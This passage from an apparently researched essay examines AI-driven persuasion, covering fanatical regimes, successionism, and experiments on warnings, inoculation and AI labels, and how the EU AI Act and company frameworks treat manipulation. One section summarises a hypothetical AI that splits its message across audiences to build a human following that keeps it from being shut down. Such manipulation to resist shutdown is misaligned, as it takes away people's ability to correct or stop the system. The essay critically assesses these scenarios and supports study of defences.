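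AI could help a fanatical movement stay in power. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. Advanced AI might let a regime watch everyone and crush any protest, and the regime could avoid the problem of succession if its leaders lived longer or were copied digitally. An AI that obeys its owner offers no protection against this if the owner is a fanatic.

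Persuasion plays a small part in this scenario because a government that can detect and stop every protest doesn't need to convince anyone. Persuasive AI would therefore matter most while a movement was still seeking power. A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay argued that the effect of better persuasion depends on how much AI also improves the other skills that shape the future.

Fanatics also start from a weak position. The proponents count only three authoritarian states clearly under fanatical rule (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan), which together have about 2 percent of the world's people and 0.5 percent of its economic output. Dogma can also be a handicap. The Nazis hampered their nuclear programme by rejecting relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics", and a movement that trained its AI to agree with its doctrine might similarly get bad advice. But the Soviet Union built nuclear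 weapons despite its dogmas, so a regime can be practical when its power depends on doing so.

A Chinese-Indonesian sociologist objected that this way of thinking pays too little attention to the crimes of liberal societies. In 1965 and 1966, an anti-communist campaign in Indonesia killed between 500,000 and a million people, with American encouragement and support. The sociologist argued that an ideology can be most dangerous when it seems reasonable and universal, because its supporters don't recognise it as an ideology.

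The proponents condemn the killings but blame them on fanatical anti-communism and say the United States violated its own principles. Another critic replies that communists could make the same excuse for Stalin. The proponents answer that liberal democracies have to hide such crimes from their legislatures and voters, and that courts, elections and a free press can eventually expose them. By contrast, Leninism openly calls for one party to hold all power.

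This is a real difference, but the correction came too late to help the Indonesians, and an institution that takes decades to correct mistakes may be too slow for advanced AI. The category of fanaticism is also flexible enough to include a liberal state's worst acts, and if they are counted that way, the record will always make liberalism look safe. In a fairer test, historians would judge each decision by the three features without knowing which government made it.

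### An AI that recruits its own defenders

In these arguments, people use AI to gain power, but *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* describes a hypothetical AI that seeks power for itself by building a human following. The AI understands people very well but can run only in one large data centre. If it tried to seize factories or weapons, people would notice and shut it down, so it tries to make a large part of the public want to keep it running.

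The AI gives different audiences different versions of its message. It offers believers a religion, tells more practical people that the religion is a metaphor for an economic partnership, and tells powerful people that they should join it because it will win anyway. Each group has a reason not to correct the less sophisticated ones. As the following grows, institutions start to serve it, and followers get society to relax its rules on what AI may do, so the AI never has to break them.

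This is a scenario, not evidence, and its author calls it very uncertain. It assumes that AI stays at a middling level of ability for a long time and that one system is far ahead of the rest. It also assumes that 25 to 30 percent of the public would readily switch to a fanatical new belief. The essay cites no study for that figure, and the low conversion rates of real religious movements suggest that it is much too high.

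The campaign to save GPT-4o is a partial test of the idea, although there is no sign that the model planned it. Its users got OpenAI to restore it within days, but they couldn't stop the company from retiring it six months later. Followers can evidently make an AI harder to shut down, but these were too few, or too weakly organised, to prevent it.

An AI might not need many followers if the ones it had were powerful. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that the heads of AI companies would be the obvious targets, since they already want to believe that AI will turn out well. This is also speculation, but it identifies a gap in the evidence, because an average shift across thousands of online participants is a poor guide to what a determined persuader could do to one executive over several months.

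### Why some people might welcome a successor

Successionism is the view that AI should eventually replace humanity, or that this would at least be acceptable. One explanation for its spread is that it relieves two discomforts. Many people who build AI know the argument that it could destroy humanity, but they work to make it more powerful and want to think of themselves as good. The prospect of becoming obsolete is also sad. Successionism presents the replacement of humanity as progress and the people who bring it about as heroes.

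On this account, nobody has to design the ideology. People combine existing ideas, such as the belief that humans are cruel, that AIs deserve moral concern, or that history is moving in one direction. They repeat the combinations that give the most relief. Chatbots may contribute, since personas that claim to be conscious often talk about a partnership between humans and AI.

This is a hypothesis about why a belief spreads, and it can't show that the belief is false. Critics point out that a similar story could explain almost any belief, including the belief that AI will kill everyone, which might appeal to people because it gives them an important secret. Others doubt that successionists ever felt the discomfort. Researchers could test the hypothesis by asking new employees of AI companies how conflicted they feel about their work, then asking them about successionism two years later. If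 the more conflicted employees were no more likely to adopt it, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

Few people outside the industry face the same conflict, so the idea may never become popular. It could still matter, because the people it appeals to most have unusual influence over how AI develops.

### Do rival persuaders cancel out?

If every movement has a persuasive chatbot, their efforts might cancel out. Suppose two movements each shift their listeners by 10 points, in opposite directions. If everyone hears both, nobody's view changes overall. If half the public hears one and half hears the other, the average still doesn't change, but the two halves are 20 points further apart.

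People therefore need to hear both sides. A poll that reports only the average could miss the damage. In the conspiracy experiments, a second conversation could undo the first, at least when it followed immediately. But a movement can teach its members to distrust rivals before hearing them.

Researchers could test whether rival persuaders cancel out by randomly assigning people to hear one persuader, both or neither, and letting another group choose for themselves. The idea would gain support if, months later, people who heard both held views close to those of people who heard neither, and if most of those with a choice listened to both. It would lose support if the first persuader kept its advantage, or if people chose only the side they already favoured.

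### Does attack outpace defence?

Better models help both people who spread falsehoods and people who check them, because the same system can argue for a false claim or examine the argument. Researchers could test who benefits more by giving people an AI assistant to consult while another AI of the same generation tries to mislead them, then repeating the test with each new generation. If the misleading AI's effect grew, better models would be helping deception more than defence. If the effect shrank, Kokotajlo's first step would be wrong.

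The experiment should also include claims that are surprising but true, because if all the claims were false, an assistant that made people doubt everything would look like a good defence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that people might protect themselves by becoming stubborn and distrusting all arguments. They would then be hard to manipulate but might also reject important discoveries, as earlier societies resisted the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun.

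### Who has the tools, and who has the audience?

Unequal access and total persuasive power multiply each other. Suppose that a conversation with either side's chatbot shifts a voter by *e* points, and that one side reaches a share *a* of voters and the other a share *b*. If the effects simply add up, the average shift is:

*e* × (*a* − *b*)

If one side's chatbots reach 50 percent of voters and the other's reach 30 percent, and each chatbot shifts the voters it reaches by 2 points, the average voter moves 0.4 points toward the side with more reach. If the shift is 10 points, the average voter moves 2 points. With equal reach, the average doesn't move, however persuasive the chatbots are. More persuasive AI therefore increases the effect of any existing inequality in reach.

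Unequal control of popular AI assistants is probably more worrying than unequal access to persuasive models. A small model that runs on a laptop can be trained to persuade about as well as an older version of GPT-4o, so access to persuasive models is already fairly equal. It is much harder to get people's attention without an existing audience. Campaigns struggle to get replies to their texts, while the companies behind popular assistants already have hundreds of millions of users.

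Researchers could use local referendums to separate the two effects. They could offer the same chatbot to both campaigns in some towns, to one campaign in others and to neither in the rest. If votes shifted only where one side had it, unequal access would be the main problem. If voters also became more certain and less willing to listen where both sides had it, then, as the reader who worried about ideologies becoming harder to leave would expect, persuasive AI would be harmful even when both sides had equal access.

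## What helps people and institutions resist?

Most people can't inspect how a company trained its chatbot, but a notice could at least tell them what it has been told to do. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested such a notice on 1,500 British adults in July 2026. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, which argued for one of 60 policies using the facts-and-evidence prompt that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues. One group saw no notice, and another saw a card and a banner saying the content was AI-generated. The third group saw the same card with the chatbot's instructions added, including the position it would argue for, its method and an order to hide its goal.

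The plain AI notice made no difference. Support for the policy rose by 13.1 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw it, compared with 12.6 points among people who saw no notice. Among those who saw the instructions, it rose by only 6.3 points. This group wrote slightly more messages than the people who saw no notice, so ending the conversation early doesn't explain the smaller rise. But everyone in the study had to complete two rounds, and in real life many people might close the window as soon as they read such instructions.

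People who saw the instructions also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A campaign therefore has little reason to publish its instructions voluntarily, and if it had to publish something, it might describe its aim misleadingly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

A general warning about AI persuasion can be given without the campaign's cooperation. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning that takes about 20 seconds to read. It explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced attitude change by about 48 percent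 on average and hardly lowered participants' trust in AI.

The reductions were modest, about 1.8 points for housing policy and 3.2 points for a mix of other political questions, and the second was only borderline statistically significant. But the true relative benefit may be larger than 48 percent. The chatbots usually argued against the participant's starting position, and extreme answers tend to drift towards the middle when people answer the same question again. Some of the change without a warning was probably this drift, which no warning could prevent.

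Labeling written messages as AI-generated has worked much less well. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as paying college athletes. Some people were told that an AI model had written it, some that a human expert had, and some saw no label. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 points, and the labels made no significant difference, although more than nine in ten participants believed them. In *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, Hedrih (2026) points out that the data come from 2024 and that attitudes to AI may have changed since. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) found that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited other effects.

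### Why the aim matters more than the author

In the chatbot experiment, the AI label gave people almost no new information. At least 98 percent of participants in every group knew they had talked to AI, and almost 30 percent of those who saw no label wrongly remembered one. The lack of new information can't explain the results for written messages, because readers couldn't easily tell who had written them.

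Readers can't tell how an author chose the arguments just by knowing whether the author is a human or a machine. Suppose a woman reads 20 facts that suggest her bank is weak. The list should worry her if the writer examined the bank fairly and reported whatever turned up, but much less if the writer would have found 20 such facts about any bank. A human or a machine could have written either list, so she needs to know what the writer was trying to do.

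Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, describe how people learn about persuaders' goals and tactics over their lives and use this knowledge to decide how to respond. For example, a shopper who knows that a salesman earns commission discounts his enthusiasm. But people have to notice that someone is trying to persuade them before they can use this knowledge, and they may not notice it when they talk to a helpful, well-informed chatbot.

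Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results fit this account. People who saw the chatbot's instructions were more aware afterwards that someone had tried to persuade them, and they reported arguing back more, but they weren't noticeably angrier. The researchers measured these responses after measuring attitudes, so they can't show that the responses caused the resistance. *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a review of research on consumers, reports that such knowledge usually makes people more resistant, but that results vary widely.

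The effect of a warning also seems to depend on how much people care about the topic. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, combined the results of many earlier experiments on warnings. When people cared about the subject, or had already heard the persuasive message, a warning led them to strengthen their own case and resist. When the subject mattered less to them, a warning could shift them towards the persuader's position before they heard the message, perhaps because changing their minds in advance felt less embarrassing than being persuaded.

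In the experiments on conspiracy theories, by contrast, warned believers changed their minds about as much as unwarned ones. One possible reason is that the chatbot had good evidence about a factual question, and that evidence is equally strong whatever the chatbot's purpose. Orchinik and Rand used political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, and they acknowledge that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs.

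None of these political experiments tested whether warnings made people's opinions better. Someone who responds to a warning by thinking harder about their own side can protect a mistaken belief as well as a correct one. A health service that used a chatbot to explain vaccines would also have to disclose that it was trying to persuade people, and the chatbot might lose half its effect.

### Warnings during the conversation

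*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings that appear during a conversation with a chatbot. In the study, 488 Americans sought advice from a chatbot with a hidden, harmful aim. For example, it nudged people who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. After its third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, these participants also saw tags on replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure, and could click to see which words were flagged and why.

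Participants without these warnings moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's position, while those with them moved 3.3 points, or 78 percent less. They challenged the chatbot about its motives in fewer than 5 percent of their messages, and about 40 percent of the messages showed no resistance. The experiment didn't include a group that saw only the opening notice, so it can't show how much the detailed explanations added.

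The bigger problem is that the warning system could read the chatbot's private plan for each reply, and someone who wanted protection from another company's chatbot would have no access to its plans. When Smith and colleagues tried to detect manipulation from the conversation alone, two human judges agreed only moderately, and a language model's judgments hardly matched theirs.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested a separate model that reads only the conversation and looks for tactics such as flattery or favouring a brand. When the model detected one, an animated dog on the screen alerted the participant. Participants followed 72 percent of the chatbot's manipulative recommendations without warnings and 54 percent with immediate warnings. Making people write a response to each warning seemed to weaken the benefit, perhaps because it distracted them. Teaching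 people about the tactics beforehand had no clear effect, but with only 150 participants in five groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

Most participants never reported a manipulative message, even in the group that resisted best. Flattery was especially hard to spot, with people reporting it only 4 percent of the time but following the advice that came with it 77 percent of the time. People can evidently resist a suggestion without being able to name the tactic behind it, so quizzes about manipulation may be a poor measure of how well people resist it.

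### Inoculation

Inoculation means warning people about a persuasive technique, with a weakened example, before they meet it. The name comes from vaccines, which expose the body to a harmless form of a disease. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, made five videos, each about a minute and a half long, that take viewers through three steps:

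1. The video warns viewers that someone may try to mislead them.
2. It explains the technique and what is wrong with it.
3. It shows a harmless example, often a joke, so that viewers can practise recognising the technique.

One video covers false dilemmas, such as the claim that a country must choose between improving its schools and dealing with crime. Others cover scapegoating and emotional language. Because the videos teach viewers to recognise techniques instead of correcting particular claims, they could in principle help against doctrines that don't exist yet.

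In six randomised experiments with 6,464 people, the videos improved viewers' ability to recognise the techniques by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. They had smaller effects on which posts people trusted and said they would share. Roozenbeek and colleagues then ran two of the videos as adverts on YouTube and asked some viewers a single question within a day. The improvement among 22,632 respondents was statistically significant, but it was at most 4 or 5 percentage points, just below the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would be worthwhile.

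*Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger benefit from a later trial on Instagram. The researchers showed young British adults a 19-second advert about emotional manipulation, which used the invented headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer". Afterwards, 60 percent of those who answered a one-question quiz recognised manipulation in another headline, compared with 38 percent of a control group. Five months later the gap was still about 22 points.

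This result is weaker than it looks. The quiz had only two options, so random guessing would have produced a score of 50 percent, and the control group did worse than that. Only about 1 percent of the people invited to answer did so. The treatment group included only people who had chosen to watch at least half of the advert, and they may already have been more interested in the subject.

Recognising manipulation matters less if people go on sharing it. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, tried to measure whether an inoculation video changed what people shared on Twitter (now X), using adverts aimed at up to 967,640 accounts. In the first of two studies, about 0.47 percent of posts with links led to unreliable sites in both the inoculation and control groups. But only about 7.5 percent of the accounts probably saw an advert,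 so even if the video had cut such sharing by 10 percent among people who saw it, the group's average would have fallen by less than 1 percent. The trial therefore can't show whether the video reduces sharing.

### How quickly inoculation fades

The best evidence on fading comes from Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, who ran five experiments with 11,759 people. In one, participants read a message explaining that scientists agree about climate change and that a misleading petition would claim otherwise. In another, they played *Bad News*, a game in which the player spreads misinformation to learn how it works. These were the effects, in standard deviations:

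| Type of inoculation | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written message | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24, possibly chance | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The videos could also remain effective for about a month, though earlier research found that the effect of one disappeared within 48 hours. How much people remembered was the best predictor of how long the protection lasted. A booster in the climate experiment improved people's memory of the message but didn't make them more motivated to resist misinformation.

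A warning that protects people for a month might be enough for an election campaign. But a movement that recruits all year and meets every week could wait for the warning to wear off, unless schools or platforms repeated it.

### Does inoculation make people distrust everything?

Critics of inoculation worry that it teaches people to distrust everything. Some of them reanalysed experiments on *Bad News* and a similar game, and found that players had become more likely to call any headline false but no better at telling true headlines from false ones. Where most news is accurate, that would do more harm than good. Suppose 95 stories in a hundred are true, and a warning makes readers reject an extra fifth of both the true and the false ones. They would then reject 19 more true stories and only one more false one.

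The broader evidence on inoculation is more favourable. In *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) measured people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news separately from their general tendency to disbelieve. Across 33 experiments with about 37,000 people, inoculation games and videos improved this ability without making people more likely to disbelieve news in general. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, which combines 42 studies, found that inoculation made people slightly more willing to believe true information but didn't clearly reduce their willingness to share false information.

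The worry is better founded for other measures. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested fact-checks, tips for spotting fake news, and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. In the United States and Poland, most of these reduced belief in false claims but also in true ones. Both effects had disappeared a week later among the Americans, the only group the researchers contacted again.

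Individual inoculation videos can have the same problem. *Tune in to the prebunking network!* (2025) reports that a video about moving the goalposts seemed to make people more distrustful overall but didn't make them better at spotting the trick. This matters for engineered ideologies because a movement moves the goalposts when it explains away a failed prediction.

A movement can also use inoculation. The chatbot in the banking movement warned a member that journalists would soon attack the group, then told her why she shouldn't believe them. Researchers use the same method, a warning followed by a refutation. Inoculation protects whatever belief a person already has, so it favours whoever reaches people first.

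Refutations may come too late once people hold a belief. *Fighting fire with fire* (Biddlestone, Green and colleagues, 2025) tested messages that refuted conspiracy theories about Covid vaccines and climate change. Some of the messages also said that powerful groups had deliberately spread the theories. In two experiments with about 1,800 people, neither kind of message reduced belief in the theories themselves.

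### How people leave

People who have belonged to a movement for years have usually heard many arguments against it. Eileen Barker found that most people who joined the Unification Church through a London workshop left voluntarily within two years. Researchers have interviewed former and current members of such groups to try to find out why some leave and others stay.

*Families and Cults* (Wright and Piper, 1986) compared 45 former members of three controversial religious movements with 45 current members. People who had been close to their families as teenagers, and whose parents disapproved of the movement, were more likely to have left. This suggests that parents can disapprove openly and still keep a relationship that makes leaving easier. But leaving may have made former members remember their families more warmly, and interviews can't rule that out.

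Wright's later book, *Leaving Cults* (1987), describes how doubts often began when something interrupted the group's control over daily life, such as time away from other members or a romance the leaders hadn't approved. Other members became disappointed with the leaders' conduct or saw that the promised change in the world wasn't happening.

People sometimes leave a group while still believing its ideology. For *Why They Leave* (2017), Mary Beth Altier and colleagues analysed 87 autobiographical accounts by people who had been involved in terrorism. The writers more often attributed leaving to disputes with leaders, disappointment with the group's strategy, unpleasant daily work or exhaustion than to a loss of faith in its ideology. Few people write memoirs, so the sample is biased. Still, the accounts suggest that offering members a place to stay may do more to help them leave than another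 argument about doctrine.

A member with a friend outside the group can check the group's claims with that friend, has less to lose by leaving, and can see that outsiders aren't all as the doctrine describes them. Sabbath dinners helped Derek Black, who was seen as a future leader of American white nationalism, in these ways. A person who confides only in the movement's own chatbot has none of these advantages.

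Even a moderate increase in departures could stop a movement from growing. In the earlier example of a new faith, the reproduction number, R, was 1.2 if adherents stayed for six years but 0.8 if they left after four. If a warning also halved the conversion rate, R would fall to 0.4. But nobody has shown that a warning that halves how much people's opinions change also halves the number who convert.

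The trials of warnings and inoculation tested single messages, conversations or techniques, and none tested whether a committed member would become less loyal:

| Measure | What researchers measured | Longest follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing the chatbot's aim | Opinion on one policy | Same session |
| General warning about AI | Political opinions and a choice between two charities | Same session |
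| "AI-generated" label | Opinion on one policy | Same session |
| Warnings during a conversation | One belief, or whether people followed advice | Same session |
| Inoculation | Recognising a technique, or trust in misleading content | Five months |
| Ties outside the group | Whether members left | Years, but without an experiment |

*Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* comes closest to an exception. It tested inoculation against extremist videos, measuring whether people accepted the videos and would share them. It didn't measure whether people joined or left any group or movement, and it didn't follow them over time.

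Researchers could run a better test with heavy users of companion chatbots instead of cult members. They could coach the relatives of some users to keep in regular, uncritical contact, give the relatives of others ordinary advice, and compare how the users were doing a year later.

### The European Union's ban on manipulation

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. A similar notice made no difference in an experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, who see a better model in a separate EU regulation on political advertising. That regulation requires adverts to name their sponsor and, if they target people using personal data, to explain how, but it doesn't cover chatbots. In the United States, two bills introduced in 2023 to require AI labels did not pass, according to Stanford HAI's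 *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness*.

The AI Act also bans some kinds of influence outright. Its Article 5 has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The main ban on manipulation applies only if all of these conditions are met:

1. Someone sells, deploys or uses an AI system that influences people below the level of awareness, or through purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
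2. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. This leads them to make a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm to them or others, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission published guidelines on these conditions in February 2025, though only the courts can give a binding interpretation. The guidelines exclude lawful persuasion, in which a system is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people free to decide. According to the guidelines, a system can also learn to manipulate without anyone intending it, for example because training on human ratings rewarded manipulation. The conditions can be met even if the company intended no harm.

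Spreading an ideology through open persuasion would therefore probably be legal. Suppose the banking movement's chatbot introduced itself as a recruiter, asked people to join and give a tenth of their income, and argued only from accurate figures. It would not meet the first condition, no matter how many people it converted or how much they later regretted it. A ban that covered this chatbot would also cover a church that used one to explain why its members should tithe.

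The movement as first described is more likely to break the law. Its program saves invitations for the nights after a man has quarrelled with his wife, and keeps whichever excuse for a failed prediction loses the fewest members. Both look like manipulative techniques, and losing a tenth of one's income for years could count as significant harm. It would be hard to prove that a particular member would otherwise have refused to join. But the program compares different messages on similar people, so a regulator who obtained its records could see how many extra recruits each trick produced. This would be better evidence than courts ever had about human preachers.

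Article 5 separately bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again only if this distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. The guidelines say that loneliness, which was the banking movement's most effective opening, doesn't count as such a situation because anyone can experience it, although exploiting it might still break the main ban.

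The law is also poorly suited to beliefs that nobody designed. A regulator could investigate whether a company's flattering chatbot manipulated its users, but couldn't stop those users from telling one another that it was conscious. An operator who runs a downloaded model under a false name may also be hard to find. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43 percent of the AI's comments in the secret Reddit experiment claimed a personal or professional identity. They argue that disclosure rules alone can't solve this, and that auditors should also examine how AI systems make themselves seem credible.

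### What AI companies promise

Large AI companies publish frameworks setting out which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. The company's 2026 experiments with Gemini 3 Pro and more than 10,000 people offer a way to measure this ability, but they lasted only a single session. A model could stay below the threshold in such tests and still win people over during months of daily conversation.

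OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The first version, published in 2023, had tracked it alongside dangers such as cyberattacks. At the most serious level, a model would be able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. The company said it would instead deal with the risk through its rules for how models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

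| | Google DeepMind, September 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Is persuasion or manipulation a tracked danger? | Yes, harmful manipulation | No longer |
| Main protection | Tests for a threshold, with extra precautions if a model reaches it | Rules for models and users, and investigations |
| Main weakness | Short tests may miss slow influence | No set level of ability triggers extra precautions |

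OpenAI's approach can work well in particular cases. In the conspiracy experiments, its GPT-5.2 mostly refused to argue for false theories, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro argued for them effectively. Before the 2026 midterms, ChatGPT almost never told people whom to vote for. But it became less cautious after the election, and a company can change such behaviour without telling anyone. Outsiders can hold a company to a published threshold, although the company still decides whether a model has reached it.

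Neither approach covers models that people download and modify themselves, because no company is watching how they use them.

### What restrictions on persuasion could cost

A ban on using a popular chatbot for political campaigning may hurt a tenants' group more than a governing party, because the party can afford consultants and television adverts, while the tenants may have nothing else as cheap and effective. Strict rules on the best-known products may also give dishonest groups an advantage, since they can use other models and ignore the rules.

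Laws against manipulating people's beliefs have long been used against unpopular minorities. In 1986 Minos Kokkinakis, a Jehovah's Witness, visited a woman in Crete and began to discuss religion. Her husband, a cantor at the local Orthodox church, called the police. Greek courts convicted Kokkinakis of proselytism, which the law defined to include taking advantage of a person's inexperience, trust, need or naivety. In 1993 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the conviction had violated his freedom of religion, because the Greek courts hadn't shown that he had used improper means. The court accepted that a state could punish proselytism by such means.

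Article 5 is narrower than the Greek law because it covers only AI systems and requires significant harm. But someone still has to decide when influence becomes manipulation, so it carries the same danger of paternalism. A government that disliked a protest movement could claim that the movement's chatbot exploited young people's fears about the climate and led them to risk arrest. The movement's main protection is the requirement to show that the chatbot impaired young people's ability to make an informed decision, and that protection depends on independent courts.

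Governments can avoid part of this problem by regulating what a group takes from its members instead of what it teaches them. In 2022 a man whose mother had given the Unification Church a fortune shot dead Japan's former prime minister, Shinzo Abe. Later that year Japan passed a law that bars organisations from pressing people to borrow money or sell their homes in order to donate, and lets donors cancel gifts obtained by exploiting their fears. A court may still have to judge whether someone exploited a donor's fear, but it can enforce the rule about homes and loans without judging any doctrine.
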